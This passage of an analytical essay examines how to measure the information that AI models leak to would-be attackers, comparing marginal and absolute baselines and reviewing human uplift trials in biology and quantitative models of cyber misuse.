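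Evaluators also have to decide which models to include in the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) asks whether it should include any current AI systems and, if so, whether a company may include its own. Comparing a new model with the company's previous one is convenient, and the UK's AI Security Institute has done so, but each release then makes the next one look less significant. The paper also considers including systems that competitors are expected to release, but warns that each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

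### When the baseline moves

A search engine's usefulness to attackers changes fairly slowly, while open-weight models change every few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long they took to match scores that publicly available proprietary models had reached on a general capability index. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level the proprietary Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research group with its own index, put the average lag from January 2026 at four months. Both indexes cover general ability, so the lag in hazardous knowledge could be shorter or longer.

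Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, 64 days after Fable 5.1 launched. Fable 5.1 had not changed, but the lead it held at launch over the best open-weight model was gone, at least on this index. A marginal figure, meaning one measured against a baseline, therefore needs a date. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks and gave 10 of them a score of 10% or less for tracking changes in outside risk, such as what attackers can do. An outdated baseline at least errs towards caution, since it makes a new model look more dangerous relative to current alternatives than it is.

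The larger dispute is about what happens over several generations of models. Suppose three models are released one after another, and open-weight models match each one before the next is released. On a question that the internet doesn't help answer, each new model adds independent evidence that favours the correct option 4 to 1. The novice uses everything available at the time.

| New model | Belief without it | Belief with it | Marginal IIL (bits) | IIL from the no-AI baseline (bits) |
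|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Second | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.47 | 1.48 |
| Third | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.17 | 1.85 |

If a company acts only on a marginal leakage of 0.7 bits or more, it releases all three models without further safeguards, and the novice goes from guessing to near certainty. Every model adds the same amount of evidence, so the marginal figure shrinks because there is less left to leak, not because later models are better guarded.

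*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes the same pattern for risk in general. It distinguishes a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Under a post-AI baseline, each model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The developer policies it reviewed were inconsistent about which baseline they used.

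Still, there is a good case for the marginal figure. A provider controls only its own model, and refusing to repeat what everyone can get elsewhere inconveniences legitimate users and protects almost nobody. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) takes this view of models that replicate cheap, accessible capabilities, though it adds that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what is already available. Williams and colleagues note that marginal risk is also easier to measure, because catastrophes are too rare and too dependent on circumstances for anyone to estimate their total probability well. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage if competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards.

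Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six of the 13 organisations with published frameworks took competitors' models into account. Anthropic's policy at that time allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous capability without equivalent ones, on the grounds that Anthropic would add little to the risk. OpenAI's policy had a similar clause with more conditions. The company would have to confirm the situation rigorously, judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

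Critics reply that such clauses let the least careful company set the standard for everyone, because when one provider weakens its safeguards, the baseline rises and the others can weaken theirs. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* calls the use of earlier open-weight releases to justify new ones "a slippery slope". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines could hide a rise in total risk. OpenAI's last condition seems designed to prevent this decline in safeguards, but it only slows the decline if several companies each keep their safeguards just stronger than those of the next weakest company.

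A forum post, *Marginal risk is BS*, compares marginal-risk reasoning to that of a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The comparison is less damaging to marginal figures than it looks. If nine other laboratories are equally careless, the tenth still adds about 0.9 percentage points to the monthly risk, so a marginal calculation would attribute almost as much risk to it as to the first. Leaked facts mostly don't add up the way these accident risks do, because someone who has read a fact once learns nothing from a second copy.

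Williams and colleagues offer an analogy that fits leakage better, in which a worker spends time at five asbestos mines and exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal disease. Each company can truthfully say that its own precautions would not have saved the worker, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable. Similarly, if five models each supply the same forbidden answer, each has zero marginal leakage given the other four, even though the attacker got the answer from at least one of them.

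Meta has moved away from the strictest marginal test. Its first framework, from 2025, counted a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. None of the five models in the example would qualify. The test in the second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to such a scenario, so all five could qualify.

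A provider can't tell from an absolute figure whether refusing would help. Measuring from a pre-AI baseline also gets more artificial every year, because it requires attackers who behave as if the models of the past few years didn't exist. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) avoids the need for such attackers by using historical frequencies, past incidents and expert judgement to estimate what the risk would be without language models, and then estimating how much the models add. This works better for cyberattacks, which have many past cases, than for attacks that have hardly ever happened.

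The two kinds of figure are easy to report together. For the third model in the table, an evaluator can publish three beliefs: 0.25 with no AI, 0.84 with the best alternatives and 0.96 with the new model. Readers can calculate either leakage from these, but not from "0.17 bits" alone. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* makes a related point. Where AI worsens an existing danger, it recommends basing thresholds on the increase in risk, stated in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks.

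Reporting both marginal and total leakage also separates two decisions that people in the dispute tend to confuse. A small marginal leakage is a reason to doubt that one provider's refusal will achieve much, but a large total is still a reason for providers and governments to act jointly, for instance on how developers test open-weight models before release, when they can still be withheld. Anthropic partly recognized this in its 2025 clause, which promised that if the company lowered its safeguards to match a competitor's, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate that risk.

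## Whether novices or experts gain more in practice

In the 20-to-1 example, every attacker understood the response equally well, but real novices often understand less than experts do. They may not know the technical terms or may overlook the one sentence that matters, so a response that is strong evidence to an expert can be weak evidence to them. Leakage in the example was far higher for the novice than for the expert, and that could change if attackers differ in how well they understand the response.

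### What a reader can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a kind of information that depends on the reader. Its motivating example is a set of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By Shannon's measure, the messages contain a lot of information about the opponent's plans, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to everyone else.

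In the definition, a reader is a set of prediction rules. Each rule takes a text, or no text at all, and gives a probability for every possible answer. The reader's uncertainty is the lowest average of −log₂(probability given to the correct answer) that any rule in the set can achieve. Then:

usable information = uncertainty without the text − uncertainty with the text

This equals Shannon's mutual information when the set contains every possible rule, but the two can be very different when it contains only the rules a limited reader can follow.

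Suppose the note beside the safe gives the last digit in binary, as 0111. The note gives 3.32 bits of usable information to someone who reads binary and none to someone who doesn't. If a second line explains that 0111 means 7, the mutual information stays the same, since the second line follows from the first, but the usable information for the second reader rises from 0 to 3.32 bits. In Shannon's theory, processing a text can never add information about the answer. Usable information is defined to allow such gains, because a decrypted or explained text helps a limited reader more than the original does.

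In the 20-to-1 example, suppose the response gives the expert the full 20 to 1, the half-informed attacker 10 to 1, and the novice only 2 to 1.

| Attacker | Prior | Ratio the attacker can use | Posterior | IIL (bits) | IIL with full understanding (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.25 | 2 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 1.56 |
| Half-informed | 0.50 | 10 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Expert | 0.95 | 20 to 1 | 0.997 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

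The half-informed attacker now gains most. Novices have the most to learn but can't understand the response well. Experts gain little even though they understand it perfectly, because they have almost nothing left to learn. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) similarly suggest in their review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, that in biology, people with basic university training may benefit more than novices because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers, while specialists mostly gain speed and breadth.

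The ranking depends on the ratios in the table, though, and those are invented. The novice overtakes the half-informed attacker once the novice's usable ratio passes about 4.7 to 1. Asking the model to explain its answer could raise the ratio that far, since an explanation works like the second line on the note. If it brings the novice to 10 to 1, their belief reaches 0.77 and their IIL is 1.25 bits. Unlike a textbook, a language model can rephrase a paragraph as often as a confused reader asks. An evaluator who shows novices a fixed response and allows no follow-up questions will probably underestimate what leaks to them.

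A novice benefits from an explanation only if they notice that they have missed something and the explanation is correct. Usable information, as Xu and colleagues define it, can never be negative, because the definition assumes that the reader uses the best rule available and can ignore the text. People are not that careful, so a novice who trusts a wrong answer ends up further from the truth, while an expert may spot the mistake and discard it.

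The practical approach is to give people a model and measure how much better they do with it, because nobody can write down all the rules a human novice is able to follow.

### Written tasks

No published trial seems to have given novices and experts the same model and the same tasks in large enough numbers to compare their gains. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes the closest one, which recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students with at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. Everyone answered five research questions about stages of creating a biological threat, and graders scored the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4.

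GPT-4 raised the experts' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale and the students' by 0.25. Average completeness scores rose by 0.82 for experts and 0.41 for students. None of these differences was statistically significant, and with about 25 people in each arm, only a very large effect would have been.

Experts appeared to gain more than students, but they used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students used the ordinary version. The students were also more experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25, and the company declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the groups. On two of the five tasks, GPT-4 brought the students up to the level of experts who had only the internet, which suggests that it could replace a good deal of training on some questions.

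Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found much larger gains with newer models. They tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Some worked with only the internet, and others could also use several leading models from mid-2025. Adjusted accuracy was about 5% with only the internet and just over 17% with models, an increase of about three and a half times. The paper's headline figure, that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds.

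Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. On a virology test, for example, novices with models scored 27.7%, experts 22.2% and novices without models 5.1%. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, far less than the novices could spend on some tasks. The comparison therefore shows that a novice with a model and plenty of time can outperform a hurried expert without one. Because no experts used a model, it can't show whether novices or experts gain more from using one.

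The written and multiple-choice results also come from only ten people, though each answered many questions. The other 47 participants had technical backgrounds and worked on coding problems, typically one each.

The models often did better alone than novices did with them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices with access to models scored 25.3%. On another test, the best model scored 60.5% and the novices 42.2%. Much of the information the models could supply therefore never made it into the novices' answers. Deferring to the model more was associated with better scores, so part of the problem was that novices rejected or altered good answers they couldn't evaluate. Sometimes the novices with models did better, as on a broad set of very hard academic questions, where they scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%.

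### Trained biologists and specialists

Trials with trained people are smaller, and most come from one developer, Anthropic. *Human uplift trials* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) summarizes an early planning trial that compared groups of eight to ten contractors with and without access to a version of Claude that had no safeguards. The contractors had up to two days. Anthropic later recruited biologists with doctorates, and it describes the results in its system cards, the documents it publishes alongside new models.

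For the Claude Mythos Preview card of April 2026, Anthropic gave biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons background 16 hours to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 failures and did significantly better overall than six people with only the internet. Ten people using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. In an earlier trial, which had its own control group of 11, ten people using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6.

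Trained biologists do seem to gain from a model, at least when writing protocols. But people did worse with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, which is a reason not to read too much into averages from ten people. The Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped. Nobody wrote a protocol without critical failures. Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 failures over five runs, about the same as the people using it, so general training in biology added little that the graders could detect.

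Anthropic's later exercises compared specialists with generalists. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using language models and had 16 hours to work out how to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. In the exercise reported in the Claude Mythos 5 card of June 2026, two of the three teams with a general microbiologist beat all three teams with a plant disease specialist on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic repeated the exercise with two specialist teams and three generalist teams, and reported the results in the September card for Claude Mythos 5.1. This time the specialists did slightly better, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' submissions apart.

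Specialists would probably have done much better than generalists without a model, and if so, the generalists gained more from it. Neither exercise tested this, because every team had the model. The June result could also be due to chance. If the six teams had finished in random order, generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five. These generalists also had doctorates in microbiology, so they resemble the half-informed attacker more than the novice. And they had a partner whose job was to get the best out of the model, which most attackers would not have.

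In the June card's evidence on chemistry, Anthropic found that the model provided more capability to users with more expertise, and that non-experts with the model did significantly better than non-experts with only the internet. These findings are compatible because the first is about how good the final work was, and experts would probably have done better work than non-experts even without the model. The second is about how much the model added for non-experts, and the card gives no matching figure for experts.

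Experts who tested Mythos Preview reported that it helped most in areas the user knew least about. One cautioned that this might be partly an illusion, since people are bad at noticing errors outside their own field. The September card supports that caution. Testers found that Mythos 5.1 gave optimistic plans and readily revised them when challenged, so users who knew what to challenge caught more of the errors, while other users kept them in their plans.

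Skill also affects which responses an attacker gets. The 20-to-1 example gave everyone the same response, but in practice people ask different questions. When ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop their own plans, graders noted cases where it elaborated on an unworkable idea without questioning the premise. The confidently wrong attacker gained 1.12 bits in the 20-to-1 example, but might gain nothing if the model builds on their mistake. This could be changing, since staff scientists who tested Mythos 5.1 said it challenged weak ideas. They still needed their own expertise to phrase useful questions.

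### In the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help novices carry out laboratory work, as distinct from writing protocols. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attended up to 39 four-hour sessions and attempted five tasks, with no instruction beyond safety training and a short course on using language models. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off.

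The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

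Other results lean towards a modest benefit. On the task of growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In an analysis of all the tasks combined, which they devised afterwards, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of people with models than without reached the step.

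The trial gives some reason to doubt that novices can solve their problem by asking for more explanation. Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but heavier users were not significantly more successful at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Some of what they needed to know, such as how healthy cells look, is easier to learn from a video than from text. On another task, the models often supplied incorrect details. Participants with models requested their materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

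Hong and colleagues also checked whether prior biology experience changed how much people benefited, and found no sign that it did (P = 0.27). This is weak evidence about whether novices or experts gain more, because they could test it only on the cell-growing task and most participants had little experience. On a 30-point scale of biology experience, 84% scored 10 or below.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller trial with ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model finished, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur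 about a quarter of the time. The paper reports that four people with the model and three without it had finished after a second attempt, but its description of the internet-only group accounts for only two. Staff helped anyone who was stuck, which probably narrowed the gap.

The observations from this trial are more useful than the counts. In early test runs with a different model, volunteers were repeatedly told to press a red button on equipment that had none. An experienced technician would ignore that instruction, but a beginner may look for the button. Some participants said that o1's answers were so detailed that reading them slowed the work down.

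The UK's AI Security Institute has reported stronger results. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write feasible protocols for a difficult virology procedure as non-experts with only the internet. This result covers writing protocols, not carrying them out. The institute has also found that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they have a model, but this shows uplift only to the extent that similar people fail without one.

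Researchers also disagree about how much the need for practical skill limits misuse. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis arguing that trials like the one by Hong and colleagues understate the risk, because hands-on skill is less of a barrier than people assume. One of the trial's results fits this view, as more than half of the novices managed to grow cells with only the internet, although the task was supposed to depend on skills learned from a mentor. The other core tasks proved much harder than expected, so the importance of hands-on skill probably varies by task. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and current ones could produce different results.

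### Why a trial score is not a number of bits

Leakage measures the change in one attacker's beliefs, whereas trials usually compare the average scores of two groups. Many different changes in belief can produce the same averages.

Nearly the same accuracies can give average IILs that differ by a factor of four. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, and this example assumes that accuracy is the average probability people gave to the correct answer. If everyone went from 0.05 to 0.17 on every question, the average IIL is 0.30 bits. If they started at 0.05 on every question, became certain of the answer to about one in eight, and learned nothing about the rest, the average is 0.55 bits. If they knew 5% of the answers from the start, gave each of the other correct answers a probability of 0.001, and then became certain of another 12%, the average is 1.2 bits.

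Asking people how confident they are does not solve this. In Zhang and colleagues' study, people who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time with models and 35% without. An evaluator who used stated confidence as the posterior would credit many people with knowledge they didn't have.

Scores for written plans are even further from probabilities. In OpenAI's trial, a participant who missed an early step got no accuracy points for later steps in the same category. Suppose a task has five steps worth a point each, and the model supplies only the second. That raises the score of an expert who knew the other four steps from one to five, but raises the score of a student who knew only the first step from one to two.

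This is partly a result of how the task is graded, but one missing step may also be enough to stop a real project. The expert in this case does get more practical benefit from the fact, but an evaluator should report that as a difference in success, not as evidence that the expert received more information from the response.

Anthropic's count of critical failures can fall without raising the chance of success. A protocol with four failures is better than one with six, and the improvement suggests that its writer learned something. But any one failure ruins the procedure, so the chance of success is zero in both cases.

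### Floors and ceilings

A trial can't show how much a model helps people if almost nobody or almost everybody can finish the task. When skill groups differ in how close they are to these extremes, the trial can measure different gains for them even if the model helps each group equally.

Suppose a project has ten steps, all of which must succeed. An untrained person, a trained person and a veteran each attempt it. A model doubles each person's odds of success at every step.

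| Person | Success per step, without and with the model | Chance of finishing without it | Chance of finishing with it | Gain (percentage points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50%, 67% | 0.1% | 1.7% | 1.6 | 18 |
| Trained | 80%, 89% | 10.7% | 30.8% | 20.1 | 2.9 |
| Veteran | 98%, 99% | 81.7% | 90.3% | 8.6 | 1.1 |

The trained person gains the most in percentage points and the untrained person the least, but by ratio the untrained person gains the most by far. The model helped all three in exactly the same way at each step. Unlike in the reworked 20-to-1 example, the trained person did not understand the model's answers best, though someone who saw only the gains in percentage points might conclude that.

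It would also be hard for a trial to detect the untrained person's 18-fold improvement. With 76 untrained people in each arm, about one would finish with the model and probably none without it. The trial by Hong and colleagues may have had a similar problem, since very few people finished in either group, although those with models got further through the individual steps.

The other laboratory trial also had a ceiling effect. On the first day, four of the five people without a model succeeded, so the model could raise the success rate by at most 20 percentage points. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing procedures that very few people can complete unaided. This helps avoid a ceiling, but if the procedure is too hard, hardly anyone will finish with the model either. Their other suggestion, to split the work into stages and let everyone attempt each stage even if they failed the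 one before, seems better.

Giving both groups too much help can hide a model's benefit, much as a ceiling on scores can. For one of their eight problem sets, Zhang and colleagues gave participants the research paper that the task was based on. The group without models scored 58.2% and the group with models 53.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that the paper already supplied most of what a model could add.

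Real differences in prior knowledge can also produce a larger gain for experts, which makes such a gain even harder to interpret. The expert in the worked example starts at 0.95, but real experts often start much lower on hard questions, which leaves them plenty to learn. Chan and colleagues cite the virology test on which specialists scored 22.1% on questions in their own areas, while the best model scored 43.8%. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models exceed its PhD-level baseline by up to 60% on some open-ended questions in chemistry and biology.

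Suppose an expert gives the correct option a probability of 0.22 and a student gives it 0.02, and both fully understand a 20-to-1 response. The expert's IIL is 1.66 bits and the student's is 1.12. The expert gains more only because the same evidence leaves the expert more confident in the correct option. If a trial finds that experts gain more, the cause could therefore be their priors, their better understanding or the way the task is scored. To separate these, researchers would have to test what people know beforehand and then give everyone some of the same responses to interpret.

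### What nobody has measured

No published trial appears to have measured how much a model helps experts in a laboratory. The trials with experts assessed only written plans, and the laboratory trials used only novices. The closest evidence on trained people in the laboratory comes from Chan and colleagues, who describe junior researchers carrying out successful experiments with a gene-editing assistant. This shows that such a system can guide people with some training, but not how well they would have done without it.

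Experts could plausibly gain either a lot or a little from a model. A lack of practical skills held novices back. Experts already have those skills, so the model only has to supply the missing knowledge, and they can more easily notice when it is wrong. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may be why AI systems have worked well for trained researchers but did little for the novices in their trial. But experts may already be able to complete most procedures, in which case the model would mainly save them time. A trial that recorded only success or failure would then find almost no benefit, even if the work took half as long.

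The written trials can't show whether novices or experts gain more in practice. A model that removes two errors from an expert's protocol might save months of failed experiments, or no time at all if the expert would have noticed both errors on the first day in the laboratory. The effect of errors that the model introduces is also uncertain, because an expert might catch them on paper, catch them later after some wasted work, or miss them.

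A direct comparison would put novices, partly trained people and experts through the same harmless procedure, with members of each group randomly assigned to use either the model or the internet alone. Everyone assigned the model would use the same version, with the same refusal behavior or none, and the researchers would record time and progress at each stage. The procedure would have to challenge experts without stopping every novice at the first step, which may require different stages for different groups. Chan and colleagues recommend part of this design, reporting uplift separately for each level of expertise. They also point out that a small relative gain can matter more for a well-staffed, well-equipped group than a large one does for a lone beginner, because the group is better able to act on it.

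## Averaging over plausible attackers

A provider usually has to set one policy for everyone who asks a question, because it can't tell novices from experts. It therefore needs a single figure that combines the leakage to different attackers. One option is average leakage, which the evaluator calculates by multiplying the leakage to each type of attacker by a weight for how much that type counts, then adding the results.

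Suppose that 70% of attackers are novices, 20% are half-informed and 10% are experts. In the 20-to-1 example, where everyone fully understands the response, their IILs are 1.56, 0.89 and 0.07 bits. The average leakage is 0.70 × 1.56 + 0.20 × 0.89 + 0.10 × 0.07, or about 1.28 bits.

### Averaging leakage or averaging priors

Averaging the priors first and calculating leakage once can give a different result from averaging the attackers' leakages. Here the averaged prior is 0.37, and an attacker who started there would end at 0.92, with an IIL of 1.21 bits. That is close to the average leakage of 1.28 bits, but the gap can be much larger. If half the attackers are novices and half are the confidently wrong attackers who start at 0.02, the average leakage is 1.34 bits, while a single attacker with their averaged prior of 0.135 would have a leakage of 1.88 bits. That averaged prior is close to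 0.10, where IIL peaks for this response, but neither group starts near there.

A third method is to average the priors and the posteriors separately and put both averages into the formula. For the 70/20/10 mix this gives 1.15 bits. It is the easiest method to apply to trials, since they report group averages. By the log-sum inequality from information theory, the result is never more than the average leakage. The earlier figure of 0.30 bits, for a rise in average accuracy from 5% to 17%, is therefore a lower limit on the average leakage.

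The weights matter more than any of this. The 70/20/10 mix counts every attacker equally, including people who could do nothing with the answer. If only 1% of novices could act on it, compared with 24.5% of half-informed attackers and 84% of experts, the attackers able to act would be 5% novices, 35% half-informed and 60% experts. Their average leakage would be only 0.43 bits.

| Attacker | IIL (bits) | Share of all attackers | Contribution (bits) | Share of those able to act | Contribution (bits) |
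|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 1.56 | 70% | 1.09 | 5% | 0.08 |
| Half-informed | 0.89 | 20% | 0.18 | 35% | 0.31 |
| Expert | 0.07 | 10% | 0.01 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Average leakage | | | 1.28 | | 0.43 |

Both averages are correct. The first measures how much a typical attacker learns, and the second measures how much a typical attacker who could use the answer learns. Novices contribute most of the first average and half-informed attackers contribute most of the second, so a provider that wanted to reduce leakage would focus on different people depending on which average it used.

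### A distribution over distributions

Each attacker's prior is a probability distribution, and the weights are a probability distribution over the attackers, so together they form a distribution over distributions. *Quantifying vulnerability of secret generation using hyper-distributions* (Alvim, Mardziel and Hicks, 2017) works out the mathematics of this structure for passwords. It represents each strategy for choosing a password as a probability distribution over all possible passwords. A second distribution gives the probability that a user follows each strategy.

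The simplest example has only two possible passwords, A and B. At one company, half the employees always use A and the other half always use B. At another, every employee chooses by flipping a coin. An attacker who targets a random employee has a 50% chance of guessing correctly at either company. If the attacker learns which strategy the employee follows, the chance rises to 100% at the first company and stays at 50% at the second. A single averaged prior would be the same for both companies, so it wouldn't capture this difference.

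Alvim and colleagues separate the two sources of protection with a product:

chance of guessing = share of success kept without knowing the strategy × chance of guessing if the strategy is known

At the first company this is 0.5 × 1, and at the second it is 1 × 0.5. The first company relies on what the paper calls security by aggregation, which fails once the attacker can tell users apart. The second relies on security by strategy, which comes from the randomness in each user's choice.

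The paper also applies this to about 350,000 leaked passwords that contain what looks like a birth year. An attacker who knows only the frequency of each password has about a 1 in 3,800 chance of guessing a random user's password in one try. Knowing the user's birth year improves that to about 1 in 174. Knowing the user's gender makes almost no difference, as Alvim and colleagues expected, because they had assigned the genders at random.

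In their work, the outer distribution describes how secrets come about. An evaluator of misuse leakage would use it to describe who is asking. The same mathematics applies, but the averaged prior means something different. A password thief who doesn't know whose account it is holds the averaged prior, whereas no attacker in the 70/20/10 mix believes the correct option has a probability of 0.37.

Averaging attackers' priors before computing leakage can give a very different result from averaging their leakage. Suppose 37% of attackers are certain of the correct answer and 63% are certain of a wrong one. The averaged prior on the correct answer is again 0.37, and a single attacker with that prior would gain 1.21 bits. The average leakage is zero, because Bayes' rule doesn't change a probability that is already 0 or 1.

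Alvim and colleagues proved that learning the strategy never makes the attacker worse off on average. Evaluators can't use this result as a shortcut for calculating average leakage, because that average can be higher or lower than the leakage from the averaged prior, as the earlier mixes show.

The paper also covers attackers who can identify only a group of strategies, such as the state a user lives in. Evaluators do something similar when they sort attackers into tiers. If half the people in the "novice" tier have a prior of 0.02 and half have a prior of 0.48, the average prior is still 0.25, but the average leakage is 1.03 bits instead of 1.56. Sorting people by years of education could easily create a tier like this, because some people with little education believe something false and others happen to have read about the subject.

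An evaluator who is unsure of the weights can average the candidates into a single set. Alvim and colleagues proved that adding a distribution over the weights, or further distributions over that one, never changes the result, because the evaluator can always multiply the probabilities through. Suppose the evaluator thinks the 70/20/10 and 5/35/60 weights are equally likely to be right. Averaging the two results, 1.28 and 0.43 bits, gives 0.85 bits. Averaging the weights first gives 37.5% novices, 27.5% half-informed attackers and 35% experts, whose average leakage is also 0.85 bits.

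The proof covers only averages. A reader who sees only 0.85 bits can't know that the evaluator was undecided between 0.43 and 1.28, so both are still worth reporting.

### Where the weights come from

To weight each level of knowledge by risk, an evaluator needs the number of people at that level who would try to cause harm, their chance of success and the damage they could do. The total number of people at that level is the easiest weight to estimate, for instance from how many have a degree in the subject, but it is a poor guide to risk because almost none of them want to cause harm.

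An attacker's skill includes at least two abilities: knowing the subject and knowing how to use a model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes attackers by six attributes, including technical ability with AI, which has five tiers, from people who only write prompts to people who can alter a model's weights. Combining these tiers with three levels of prior knowledge gives 15 types of attacker, each with its own weight in the average. An evaluator could avoid estimating all 15 weights separately by assuming that the two abilities are independent, but that assumption would need evidence.

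Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, studied how the number of potential attackers trades off against their ability in biological attacks. In their model, an attacker must complete a series of independent steps. The chance of completing each step rises with the attacker's power along an S-shaped curve. Power is distributed among attackers according to a power law, so weak actors are very common and strong ones very rare. They found that if an attack occurs, a powerful actor is probably behind it. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

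In a simplified example, 1,000 weak actors pass each step 10% of the time, and one strong actor passes each step 90% of the time.

| Steps in the chain | Expected successes, 1,000 weak actors | Expected successes, one strong actor | Weak actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.90 | 99% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.73 | 58% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 2% |

This creates a problem for weights based on past attacks. Suppose a model makes two of the five steps trivial for everyone. Weak actors' share of expected successes then rises from 2% to 58%. An evaluator who used the old weights would give almost no weight to weak actors, even though they account for nearly nine tenths of the increase in expected successes.

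Shortening the chain doesn't help weak actors much if the hardest step remains. Sandberg and Nelson (2020) found that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that for the gravest biological harms, one late step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones, and that neither biotechnology nor AI makes it easier. If so, only well-resourced groups that intend harm could succeed, and novices should get a weight near zero. Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson's paper, describing it as saying that weak actors pose most of the danger, but its abstract says the reverse, except for short chains.

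If Montague's conclusion is correct, leakage to novices is irrelevant to the worst outcomes, however many bits they gain. But the argument is theoretical, the paper acknowledges a lack of empirical data, and the estimate of the step's difficulty spans a factor of a thousand. The conclusion also applies only to the gravest harms, so novices could still deserve substantial weight in an evaluation that includes smaller attacks.

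### Counting attackers and attempts

Cybercrime offers more data. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of attack, carried out by anyone from amateurs to the most capable states. Each model multiplies four quantities:

expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage per success

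The researchers estimated these first without AI and then with AI systems of different abilities. One scenario covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies by criminal groups of about ten people, where each group counts as one actor. They put the most likely number of such groups at 10, with a 5th percentile of 1 and a 95th percentile of 40. They started from a rough count of 700 affiliates of ransomware services, assumed that about a third were groups of this size, and narrowed the number further to fit the scenario.

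Counting attempts gives attackers different weights than counting actors. If ten novices each try once and one group tries 90 times, novices are 91% of the attackers but make 10% of the attempts. In terms of leakage, the group learns the answer only once, however often it uses it. Evaluators can therefore weight by attempts to estimate how much harm an answer enables, or by actors to estimate how many people learned it.

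Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how AI would change each factor in the ransomware scenario. Some argued that AI could let groups attempt more attacks by automating the slow technical work. Others doubted that groups would want to, since more attacks bring more police attention. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of actors, than about probabilities.

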